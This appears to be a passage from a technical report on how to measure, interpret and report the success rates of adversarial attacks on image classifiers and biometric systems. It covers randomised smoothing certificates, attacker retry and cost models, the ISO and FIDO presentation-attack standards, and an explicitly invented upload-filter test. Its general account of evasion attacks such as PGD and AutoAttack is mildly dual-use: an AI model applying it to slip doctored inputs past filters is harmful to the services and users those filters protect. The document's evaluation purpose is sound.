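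The choice of interval depends on whether the tester wants to judge one network or the training method. An operator who has already trained a network and will keep using it needs an interval for that network. If 54 of 100 images are proved robust for that network, the interval is about 44% to 63%. A researcher who recommends the training method needs an interval for the average network trained this way, which has to be calculated from the spread between the ten networks and is about 34% to 75%.

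The study used only ten seeds, one four-layer design and the first 100 test images. The verifier was limited to five minutes per image, and failing to find a proof doesn't mean an attack would work. Some of the variation may therefore reflect how hard each network was to analyse rather than how easy it was to fool.

Le and Cao compare their results with eleven papers on provable robustness. The largest improvements in those papers ranged from 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. But Le and Cao trained their networks without any method for making them robust, so the standard deviation of 28.9 points may not apply to the networks in those papers.

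Their second experiment, on detecting frost in photographs of Mars, gave less dramatic results. The standard deviation was about 5 or 6 points at five of the six budgets and 11.8 at the largest. Chance alone could make ten equally robust networks differ by nearly 5 points on 100 images, so much of the variation at the five smaller budgets may be noise. That would also help explain why the two halves of the images agreed poorly at some of those budgets.

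DiffPure's first published accuracy with the larger network was 71.29%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 75%. That interval was a reasonable estimate of how the original attack would do on other images, but it couldn't account for the stronger attack that later reduced accuracy to 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise distinguish sampling variation, which intervals and significance tests address, from bias and systematic errors in measurement, which they don't.

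### Certificates: proving that no attack can work

A certificate, which proves that no change within a stated limit can alter an image's label, does apply to other attackers as long as they stay within that limit. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe certificates as sound but not complete, meaning that a certified image is safe within the limit but an uncertified one may be safe too. If certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and that also have a certificate, then for the same images and limit

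$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under the best attack}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under the tested attack}$$

Verifiers like the one Le and Cao used analyse the network's own calculations, which becomes very difficult for large networks. Randomised smoothing, the voting method described in the section on repetition, works with any network because it needs only the labels of noisy copies. To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues do the following:

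1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that label. Reusing the first copies would bias the count, because the label may have won partly by luck.
3. Calculate a one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower limit *p<sub>A</sub>* for the label's true share of the votes, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If *p<sub>A</sub>* is above one half, return the label and a radius *R*. Otherwise, abstain.

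The radius is the size of change, measured as ℓ2 length, within which the label can't change:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the value below which a share *p* of a standard normal distribution lies, which is 0 for *p* = 0.5 and 1.28 for *p* = 0.9.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and altering the image shifts the whole cloud. The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary lies perpendicular to the shift and every wrongly labelled copy is beyond it. If the correct label has a share *p<sub>A</sub>* of the votes, this boundary is σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p<sub>A</sub>*) from the image, so any smaller shift leaves more than half of the cloud on the correct side.

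If σ = 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 cat picture get the label "cat", the lower limit for the true share is 0.897. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.897) is about 1.26, so the radius is 0.63. A change of that length, spread evenly over the picture, would move each of the 3,072 values by about three brightness levels. With the same 90% of votes but only 1,000 copies, the lower limit would be 0.867 and the radius 0.56. With 50,300 votes out of 100,000, the lower limit would be 0.498, so the procedure would abstain.

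Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If all *n* copies agree, the lower limit is 0.001<sup>1/*n*</sup>, from the same calculation as for zero successes, with votes for other labels counted as successes. With 100,000 copies, the radius can be at most about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius on ImageNet:

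| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

These figures come from 500 images, so the 49% has a margin of error of about 4 points. The proof applies to each certified image, but the share of images that can be certified is an estimate from a sample.

The certificate has other limits. It has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong for any one image, because the votes are random. It applies to the label that would win with unlimited copies, and a system using far fewer may return a different one. It also covers only changes with a small ℓ2 length. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. A visible sticker can also easily exceed these radii.

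Certifying an image is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet picture, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. With 2,000 noisy copies per image, Zargarbashi and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 56.08%, but at a radius of only 0.14 and with 95% confidence.

A proposed alternative takes less computation, running the network only once after the system has chosen a label. At the same radius, this check approved 56.11% of the images, compared with 70.06% for the full procedure. While the full procedure gives a proof for each image, the check guarantees only that, on average over future images, it approves no more than a chosen share (5% in this test) whose labels an attacker has changed. An attacker who can choose which image to alter could look for images on which the check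 fails, so the 5% doesn't limit that attacker's success rate.

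## Turning a percentage drop into a security result

Suppose a developer reports that a new defence cuts attack success from 90% to 10%. If both figures come from the same images and budget, and the tester adapted the attack to the defence, the classifier now resists that attack on far more images. A buyer can't tell from these figures alone how many attackers will get what they want, because that also depends on how often they can try, what they lose when a try fails and how much harm one success does.

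### How many tries an attacker needs

If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, an attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs the smallest whole number *k* for which

$$1-(1-p)^k\ge 0.95,\qquad\text{or}\qquad k\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Success rate per try | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 95% chance | Average tries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
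| 90% | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 10 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 100 |

The defence raises the number of tries from 2 to 29. A script that uploads ten images a minute makes 29 tries in about three minutes and 299 in half an hour. Someone holding a mask up to a camera while a guard stands nearby is unlikely to get more than two.

What 29 means in practice depends on the system. If a randomised defence gives every image a 10% chance of succeeding, the attacker can send one file 29 times. With a deterministic classifier, the attacker needs 29 different images picked at random and must accept whichever one works. If the images resemble each other, they tend to fail together, and 29 may not be enough.

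An attacker who has a copy of a deterministic classifier can make all the failed tries on that copy. The operator then sees only one submission, the one that works, so a limit on tries gives no protection. The 29 tries then measure only the attacker's computing time.

### Price, detection, volume and harm

If each try costs the attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. At $2 a try, that is about $2.22 at a 90% success rate, $20 at 10% and $200 at 1%. An attacker who earns $50 per success would make money at 10% but not at 1%. One who earns $10,000 would profit at all three rates.

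Failed tries may also give the attacker away. Suppose the operator notices a share *d* of the failures and blocks the attacker for good. Each try then ends in success with probability *p*, in a block with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, or in another try. The attacker's chance of succeeding before a block is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

| Share of failures noticed | At 90% per try | At 10% per try | At 1% per try |
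|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.8% | 85% | 34% |
| 20% | 98% | 36% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 18% | 2% |

If 10% of tries succeed and the operator notices 2% of failures, noticing half of the failures instead would cut the attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked to 18%. Making the classifier ten times as hard to fool would cut it only to 34%. The formula assumes that tries are independent and that a block is permanent. If the attacker can open a new account, a block only adds the effort or expense of opening one.

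For a service with many attackers, the expected harm per day is the number of attempts times the success rate times the harm of one success. With 10,000 attempts a day, 9,000 succeed at a 90% success rate, 1,000 at 10% and 100 at 1%. Attackers may respond to the defence by sending more images. If they send nine times as many after the rate falls to 10%, 9,000 a day will succeed again.

The harm a successful attack does depends largely on what surrounds the classifier. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, gives the example of a car that mistakes a stop sign for a 45 mph sign but might still stop if its laser or radar detects crossing traffic. Lohn expects systems to resist attack mostly through such redundancy and through people who can step in, because new defences for the model itself tend to fail soon after they appear.

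### The same defence in three places

The table applies the three success rates to a face login that locks after five tries, a content filter that receives 10,000 attacks a day, and a one-time inspection, such as a scan of a single shipment.

| Use | At 90% | At 10% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face login: chance of entry within five tries | over 99.9% | 41% | 5% |
| Content filter: images that get through per day | 9,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
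| One-off inspection: chance of passing | 90% | 10% | 1% |

A 41% chance of entry per account is still a poor result for the login. An attacker with fake faces for 100 customers would expect to get into about 41 accounts before the rest locked.

The filter stops 8,000 more images a day, which is a large gain if the images are advertisements. It is much less reassuring if each image that gets through shows child abuse, or if one upload lets thousands of people copy the image.

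In the inspection, the 10% comes closest to meaning a one-in-ten chance of success, because the attacker has one try and failure may mean arrest. But a smuggler who can rehearse on the same model of scanner will bring the disguise that worked in rehearsal, and the average over all disguises is a poor estimate of that disguise's chance of success.

### Whether one working attack is enough

One view is that a system is insecure if any attack on it works, so reducing the success rate from 90% to 10% doesn't make it secure. An attacker needs only one working attack, and may be able to keep using it for a long time because, as Lohn also notes, developers often can't patch a classifier's weaknesses.

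This rule is sensible for a login that protects something valuable, and for an inspection where a single miss could be disastrous. It is little help to someone running a spam filter, which lets some spam through even when nobody attacks the model. It also gives a buyer no way to choose between two imperfect defences.

Schneier (2020), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, points out that ciphers researchers call broken can remain usable in practice, because breaking into the computer is easier than repeatedly breaking the mathematics. Likewise, an intruder who gets into a car's software could swap the labels "stop" and "45 mi/h" without altering any image. Schneier expects most attacks on machine learning systems to exploit conventional software flaws.

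That argument limits what a lower attack success rate can achieve, but the rate still matters. Schneier also says that sending a doctored input is much safer for the attacker than breaking into a network. A defence that blocks doctored inputs therefore forces the attacker to use a riskier method.

### Managing the expected loss

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that a company should treat attacks like other business risks and multiply their probability by their cost. A robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so it is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

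Their model compares an ordinary classifier of accuracy *A* with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by *z*. A share *q* of inputs are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs *c<sub>n</sub>* and a successful attack costs *c<sub>a</sub>*. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary classifier, and that the robust one treats attacked inputs like any others. The two classifiers then cost the same when

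$$c_n(1-q)(1-A)+c_aq=\big[c_n(1-q)+c_aq\big](1-A+z)$$

Solving for *z* gives the largest loss of accuracy that is worth accepting:

$$z=\frac{c_a\,q\,A}{c_n(1-q)+c_a\,q}$$

With equal costs, this is *qA*. In the example from Raff and colleagues, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model needs only about 86% accuracy, and at a hundred times as much, it needs about 47%.

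Real defences stop only some attacks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training and after adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 94.85% to 83.83% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 46.34%. It therefore adds about 11 mistakes per hundred ordinary images and prevents about 46 per hundred attacked ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, adversarial training reduces total harm only when more than 19% of all images are attacks. If a successful attack is a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, that threshold falls to about 0.24%, or one image in 420.

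Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models and should look first at other measures. In one of their cases, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese government tax system's face check and obtained $77 million. For such a system, Raff and colleagues recommend in-person registration and a cryptographic key. They do recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They also see few alternatives to robust models when attackers can take the product apart at home, as researchers did with the antivirus program Cylance. Those researchers found text that the program associated with safe files and inserted it into malicious ones.

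The weak point of this approach is *q*, the share of inputs that are attacks. Raff and colleagues base their low values partly on their own judgement, and a low share may rise as soon as somebody publishes a working attack. They suggest having people check a random sample of inputs, which gives an upper limit for the current share. If 3,000 checked images contain no attack, the share is probably below 0.1%. A service with 10,000 uploads a day could still receive up to ten attacks a day at that rate.

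Expected loss suits the content filter best, because its operator can sample many uploads and most single failures do modest harm. A bank can also use it for face logins if it knows its fraud losses and repays its customers. For a single inspection with a rare but disastrous failure, the estimate depends almost entirely on a guess at the probability of an attack.

### Average behaviour under random disturbance

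Some researchers measure how a classifier copes with random changes instead of chosen ones. The quantity is called probabilistic robustness. For an image *x* with true label *y*, it is

$$PR(x)=\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

where *δ* is a random change drawn from a stated distribution. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, connects worst-case robustness with security, and the probability of failure with safety and reliability. Engineers rarely require that a part never fail. They ask that it fail less often than some acceptable limit, and a classifier that nobody is attacking can meet such a limit even if adversarial examples exist.

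*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), reprinted in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), argues that training against the worst possible change to an input is too conservative, and that developers can keep more accuracy on unaltered inputs by asking for robustness to most changes instead of all.

Zhang and colleagues' results show how far apart the two kinds of robustness can be. The first four columns of figures below are theirs. They count kept labels only among images the network originally classified correctly. The last two columns are that share multiplied by clean accuracy, which estimates the share of all images labelled correctly. Noise levels are fractions of the brightness range, and 0.03 is close to 8/255.

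| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Labels kept, noise 0.03 | Labels kept, noise 0.08 | Correct overall, noise 0.03 | Correct overall, noise 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 76.2% | 92.6% | 72.3% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 83.5% | 82.1% |

The ordinary network gives the same label under nearly 98% of small random changes, but it fails on every image under attack. A report that it "withstands 98% of perturbations" would be true, but an operator could not use that figure to judge how often the network would fail against an attacker who searches for the other 2%.

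Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free". This is true for images that the network classifies correctly to begin with. An operator who counts all images would do better with noise training at both noise levels in the table. Adversarial training does better only with stronger noise. At 0.12, it classifies about 80% of all images correctly, compared with 66% for noise training.

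In the three uses, this measure covers accidental disturbances: poor light at a face login, compression of an uploaded picture, or electrical noise in a scanner. Calculating it requires a realistic distribution of these disturbances, which the operator may not have. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for when that distribution is unknown. Research on training also continues, for example in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026).

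### One figure for comparing methods

Researchers who develop defences need a common test, because nobody can tell which method is better if each team chooses its own images, attacks and measures. Zhang and colleagues found that earlier studies of probabilistic robustness used different measures. One study's code also counted images that the network had misclassified before they were altered. Their benchmark evaluates 229 networks on seven datasets in the same way.

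They also combine accuracy, both kinds of robustness, training time and the gap between training and test results into one score. They rescale each measure so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then take a weighted sum. With equal weights, adversarial training scores highest.

Such a score is convenient for a first ranking, but it depends on which methods are compared. If two methods have 46% and 44% accuracy under attack, their rescaled values are 1 and 0. Adding a third method with 0% accuracy raises the second method's value from 0 to 0.96. Equal weights also don't match any particular operator's needs. A bank choosing a face login is unlikely to give training time the same weight as resistance to attack, and none of the five measures includes lockouts, the price of each attempt or the harm a successful attack causes. A standard test that reports each measure separately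 gives researchers a common basis for comparison and lets each operator choose the weights.

### How face and fingerprint testers handle the problem

People who test face and fingerprint readers have dealt with the same question for years. In what they call a presentation attack, somebody shows a sensor a false finger, a mask or a photograph. Their main testing standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3 (current edition 2023), groups fakes into "species", each made by one recipe, such as fingerprints cast in the same material. Testers report the share of fakes accepted for each species separately. To summarise the results for attackers with a given level of skill and resources, they use the share for the most successful species.

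According to ISO (2023), an overall average would mislead because nobody can draw a representative sample of all possible fakes. Small differences in material, thickness or moisture can create tens of thousands of species of fake. Suppose a laboratory tests two systems on ten species, 100 times each. System 1 detects every fake from nine species and none from the tenth, while System 2 detects 85% of each species.

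| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 10% | 15% |
| Success with the best species | 100% | 15% |
| Tries for a 95% chance with that species | 1 | 19 |
| Average success if nobody can use the tenth species | 0% | 15% |

System 1 has the better average, 10%, which is also the figure in the developer's claim. But unless the operator can keep attackers from using the tenth recipe, ISO considers System 1 worse in a security analysis, because anyone who learns that recipe gets in every time.

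According to the standard, a rate above zero for a species of fake also proves only that such a fake can succeed, because a more skilled tester might get a higher rate and another laboratory might not reproduce the result.

ISO's standard describes how to test, and certification schemes set the pass marks. The FIDO Alliance is an industry group that promotes login without passwords, and its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) require tests with 14 species and 15 people. The last column is this report's own calculation for five independent tries at exactly the limit.

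| Certificate | Limit for each species | Limit over all species | Chance of entry in five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device component, levels 1 and 1+ | 15% | none | 56% |
| Device component, levels 2 and 2+ | 7% | none | 30% |
| Remote face verification | 7% | under 4% | 30% |

A skilled attacker would therefore have a considerable chance against a product at the limit. The FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limits so that they don't fail by bad luck. It also restricts remote face verification to five transactions. Laboratories should switch such restrictions off during the test, so the measured rate is for one transaction and doesn't include the added protection of the lockout.

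The two limits for remote verification catch different faults. If a laboratory tests all 14 species equally often, a product that accepts 55% of attacks from one species and none from the others accepts 3.9% on average, so it passes the overall limit but fails the per-species limit. A product that accepts 6% of attacks from every species does the reverse.

The pass marks have also changed. According to the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2019), a draft from January 2018 allowed up to 50% for any one species, as long as most stayed below 20%. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021) records a change to 7% in August 2020 and the addition of a 15% level in September 2021. So the limits reflect what the industry agreed to at the time, and they come with no calculation of acceptable harm.

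The same rules separate chance errors from attacks. For remote face verification, the system may accept strangers who show their own face at most 1% or about 0.03% of the time, depending on the level. The FIDO Alliance warns that this rate gives no information about a dedicated attack, the same distinction as between random noise and AutoAttack.

A certificate can still reduce the results to one number. The FIDO Alliance's (2024) certificate for iProov Dynamic Liveness lists an acceptance rate for fakes of 0.00%. Because this average is zero, every species tested must also have had a rate of zero. But the certificate doesn't list the number of tries. If a laboratory had tried a species 150 times without success, for example, the true rate for that species could still be about 2%, even if the tries were independent.

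### The cost of a lower rate to genuine users

A defence can also lower attack success by rejecting more honest people. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 programs that look for fake faces in images. They measured how many fakes each program missed when it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine faces, and how many genuine faces it flagged when it missed 1% of fakes. The table gives the best result for each type of impersonation. NIST, which ran the test, kept some types secret.

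| Type of fake | Fakes missed at 1% false alarms | False alarms at 1% of fakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photograph or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

Cutting the miss rate for type 4 from 13% to 1% would mean turning away a fifth of genuine users, even with the best program. A claim that a defence cuts attack success from 90% to 10% is therefore incomplete without the false alarm rates before and after. The rows also come from different programs, so a buyer can't get all the best results from a single program.

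Ngan and colleagues suggest keeping false alarms low where fraud is rare and delays are disruptive, as at automatic passport gates. For access to a bank account, they suggest keeping missed fakes low and accepting more false alarms. Similarly, a content filter that blocks too many honest uploads may harm its operator more than the attacks do, while a parcel inspector can accept more false alarms and open a few extra parcels.

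These tests cover only what somebody shows to the camera. In an injection attack, an attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a picture or video directly into the software. The trade publication Biometric Update describes this as the industry's main fear in 2026. For remote face verification, the FIDO Alliance requires vendors to document their protections against injection and laboratories to check the documents, but it sets no success rate. A product could have a perfect score against masks and photographs and still be easy to fool by injection.

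Testers of image classifiers could borrow the practice of rating each kind of attack separately, with one rating each for pixel-by-pixel changes, smooth changes, query-based attacks and printed stickers. With a majority vote, DiffPure kept 39% accuracy against pixel-by-pixel changes and 3% against smooth ones, so an average would not describe its accuracy against either. Separate ratings are not enough, though, because a gradient attack searches anew for every image, whereas a mask maker follows one recipe for many faces. Testers therefore also have to count the images on which at least one attack succeeds.

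### What official documents ask for

NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning defines common terms for attacks and defences. It is voluntary guidance and sets no maximum attack success rate.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. It gives no percentage, so a fall in attack success rate from 90% to 10% doesn't by itself show whether a system complies. The developer has to show that the remaining risk is appropriate for the system's use. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so developers need to check which date is now in force.

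## Writing the report and checking someone else's

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a success rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as the model, so a tester has to describe all of them.

These details are hard to recover later. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers on jailbreaks often define the rate ambiguously and that the published code often leaves out the calculation. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing records weren't detailed enough. A tester should publish the results for each image, along with a page explaining the test.

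### Raw results from an invented test

Everything in this example is invented. PhotoGate is an upload filter that cleans each photograph by diffusion purification with fresh random noise, then labels it "knife", "firearm" or "permitted". The service rejects photographs labelled "knife" or "firearm" and suspends an account after ten rejected uploads.

The tester altered 200 banned photographs, saved the files and submitted each one ten times. An upload succeeded if PhotoGate labelled it "permitted". The table groups the images by how many of their ten uploads succeeded. A real table would probably need a row for every number from 0 to 10.

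| Successes in ten uploads | Knives, 8/255 | Firearms, 8/255 | All, 8/255 | All, 4/255 | All, 16/255 | All, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 70 | 110 | 150 | 30 | 184 |
| 1 | 20 | 14 | 34 | 26 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 30 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 70 | 0 |
| Images | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

At 8/255, the number of successful uploads is 34 × 1 + 30 × 3 + 14 × 6 + 12 × 10 = 328. Dividing by 2,000 uploads gives a single-try rate of 16.4%. Ninety of the 200 images (45%) got through at least once.

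### The completed form

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| System and settings | PhotoGate 2.3; one purification run per upload, fresh noise each time, no majority vote |
| Decision and pass mark | Whether to rely on the filter alone. Pass mark, fixed before the test: at most 20% of banned images get through within ten uploads |
| Attacker's aim | To get a photograph of a knife or firearm labelled "permitted"; confusing the two doesn't count |
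| Attacker's knowledge and limits | Has a full copy of the system but can't predict the live system's noise; may change each pixel value by up to 8/255; may upload the finished file ten times |
| Images | Drawn at random from banned uploads that moderators had identified, until PhotoGate had blocked 100 of each kind in at least six of ten preliminary runs. This took 107 knives and 104 firearms |
| Attacks | PGD aimed at "permitted", with gradients through the whole system, 200 steps, 20 noise draws per step and ten starts; Square Attack with 10,000 queries. For each image, the tester kept the file that succeeded most often in 50 extra runs. Code and version published with the results |
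| Compute | 40,000 gradient calculations per image at each budget, plus the queries |
| Checks on the attack | With the noise fixed, PGD succeeded on 49 of 50 images. Doubling the steps raised the single-try rate by less than a point |
| Tries per image | Ten, with new noise, after the search had finished |
| Single-try rate | 16.4% (12.6% to 20.2%) |
| At least once in ten tries | 45% (38% to 52%) |
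| By class | Knives: 24.0% per try (17.8% to 30.2%), 60% in ten (50% to 69%). Firearms: 8.8% per try (5.0% to 12.6%), 30% in ten (22% to 40%) |
| By budget | 4/255: 7.2% per try (4.7% to 9.7%), 25% in ten (20% to 31%). 16/255: 55.5% per try (50.2% to 60.8%), 85% in ten (79% to 89%) |
| Unaltered banned images | 1.2% per try (0.5% to 1.9%), 8% in ten (5% to 13%) |
| False alarms | The filter blocked 12 of 400 permitted photographs, or 3% (1.7% to 5.2%) |
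| Security claim | An attacker with a copy of PhotoGate 2.3 who changes pixel values by up to 8/255 can get about 45% of knife and firearm photographs through within ten uploads, and possibly more with a better attack |

The single-try intervals come from the spread of the per-image averages, and the others are Wilson intervals. The 2,000 uploads at 8/255 give only as much information as about 370 independent uploads. The overall intervals are slightly too wide because the tester fixed the number of images in each class.

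PhotoGate fails because even the lower end of the interval, 38%, is well above the 20% pass mark. A reader can also use the raw table to check whether a stricter limit would help. With the unbiased formula from the section on repetition, the rate for five uploads is about 35% (29% to 41%), so suspending accounts after five rejections wouldn't be enough either.

PhotoGate lets 8% of the unaltered images through at least once in ten uploads, so the attack accounts for 37 of the 45 percentage points. Comparing the 45% with the 1.2% for a single upload would exaggerate the attack's effect.

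### Auditing a weak claim

Suppose a developer writes, "Our randomised defence cuts attack success from 90% to 10%. We ran AutoAttack on 100 images, with one try per image." This claim has five obvious gaps.

| Gap | Probable effect on the 10% | What to ask the authors for |
|---|---|---|
| No base | Could be too high or too low | For both systems: images tested, correct before the attack, and correct after it |
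| One try per image | Too low if the attacker can retry | Results of repeated runs on the saved altered images and on the originals |
| Standard attack only | Probably too low, perhaps by a lot | An attack adapted to the defence, its settings, and a run with the noise fixed |
| Only 100 images | No particular direction if drawn at random; too low if the authors kept only easily classified images | How they chose the images, and how many came from each class |
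| No interval | None, but the figure looks more precise than it is | The counts, or the results for each image |

Suppose the defended system labelled only 80 of the 100 images correctly before the attack, and the attack made it mislabel ten of those 80. The developer's 10% is then a share of all 100 images, and the ASR is ten out of 80, or 12.5%. If the ten errors instead include images the system got wrong even without the attack, the attack caused fewer than ten errors and the ASR may be below 10%.

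Repeated tries could change the result much more. If the single-try rate is 12.5%, the rate for ten tries could be anywhere from 12.5% to 74%, depending on how the success probability varies across images. A reader can't narrow this range without more runs.

The missing confidence interval is the easiest gap to fill. If the attack succeeded on ten of 100 independently chosen images, the 95% Wilson interval is about 6% to 17%, compared with 83% to 94% for 90 of 100. Random variation in which images were chosen therefore can't explain the drop from 90% to 10%, and the developer has probably shown that AutoAttack does much worse against the new system. A hundred images would be weaker evidence for a claim that the attack never succeeds. By Kaur's formula, 100 failures in a row reduce the odds that the true rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by only about 40%. It takes 458 failures in a row to reduce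 those odds tenfold.

The biggest doubt about a reported figure is whether the attack was strong enough. Talluri (2026) recounts in *Auto-ART* that when AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models, they measured lower accuracy than published in all but one case, often by over ten points. Later researchers built an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Both results suggest that a developer's first figure is usually too favourable. However, AutoAttack stops at the first wrong label, which can make a randomised defence look weaker than it is, so a reader shouldn't simply add ten points to the reported attack success rate.

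A failed attack is good evidence of security only if it would probably have succeeded against a weak system. In an example from Kaur, one attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. Another attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, and its failure raises the odds by only 50%. Kaur's example is about language models, but the reasoning also applies to a standard attack that fails against most randomised defences, whether strong or weak.

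The most useful things to request are the saved altered images and a working copy of the system. With these, a reader can check the count of successes, repeat the attempts and run a better attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the trained model, the code and a one-line command that classifies a given image. They report that researchers re-testing a group of defences from 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

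### How the form compares with published guidance

The checklist by Carlini and colleagues covers attacks in much more detail than the form does. It includes trying altered images from a similar undefended network, removing parts of the defence one at a time, and testing any new attack on systems known to be weak. It also has items for the threat model, clean accuracy and a curve of success against budget, but none for the number of images, how the tester chose them, confidence intervals or resubmitting the same image.

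Later revisions of the checklist place more emphasis on random restarts and on tracking the loss during the search. The loss can keep rising after the success rate has levelled off, which shows that the attack is still making progress. Tracking the loss would be a useful addition to the form's row on checks.

A missing item doesn't prove that a test is bad. Carlini and colleagues note that the defence by Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest known at the time, doesn't meet all of their items. A sensible rule from *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is to fill in every field or explain why it is empty.

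HEART is a software library for people who test AI models for the US Department of Defense. Its *Evaluation Metrics* recommends reporting performance as a function of attack effort, such as the size of the change or the number of queries. PhotoGate's form does this for the size of the change and for repeated uploads, but not for queries during the search. A service could reasonably ask for a curve against the number of queries if attackers have to search on the live system. A curve against gradient steps helps testers check whether the search has finished, but it doesn't show a limit on the attacker. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

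HEART also distinguishes "robust" accuracy, measured on all images, from "adversarial" accuracy, measured only on those the model classified correctly before the attack. Using these terms would fill the first gap in the weak claim. But HEART then suggests subtracting either one from clean accuracy, which doesn't work for adversarial accuracy because clean accuracy is measured on all images. The Tiny-ImageNet network in the first section had 25.7% clean accuracy and kept about 66% of its correct labels under attack. Subtracting gives about −40 points, which would wrongly imply that the attack improved accuracy. Subtracting adversarial accuracy from 100% gives the correct ASR of about 34%.

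Anyone using HEART should also check the attacks themselves, because HEART takes them from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). In tests by Cinà and colleagues, ART's implementation of A-PGD did much worse than another. They also note that many libraries return the last change an attack tried, not the best one it found. A newer release may have fixed such problems, which is one more reason to name the exact version.

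Guidance from other fields covers sampling better. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, has fields for the number of test items, the number of full runs, the uncertainty, how the testers chose any subset, and whether they fixed the pass mark in advance. Kaur's template for tests that find no failures adds the exact counts and the effective sample size, such as the 370 in the PhotoGate example.

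Several guides recommend a number of repetitions, but not of the same thing. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends at least ten seeds per configuration, and 30 if the effect is small. Carlini and colleagues' ten starts are for the attack's search. Talluri suggests at least 50 draws of a defence's random numbers, but gives no calculation to support that number. An entry such as "ten repeats" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester says what was repeated. For repeated uploads, ten tries per image are enough for PhotoGate because it allows only ten.

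### When there is room for only one number

A headline or a summary slide may have room for only one figure. The tester should then name the number, give its conditions and say which decision it serves. For PhotoGate, that could be:

> When the attacker had a copy of PhotoGate 2.3 and could make changes of up to 8/255, 45% of altered knife and firearm photographs got past it within ten uploads. The service shouldn't rely on PhotoGate alone.

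Other decisions require other numbers. A service that lets each sender upload a file only once needs the 16.4% rate, and one concerned mainly with knives needs the 60% rate. A researcher comparing two defences needs the difference between their attack success rates on the same images, with an interval for that difference.

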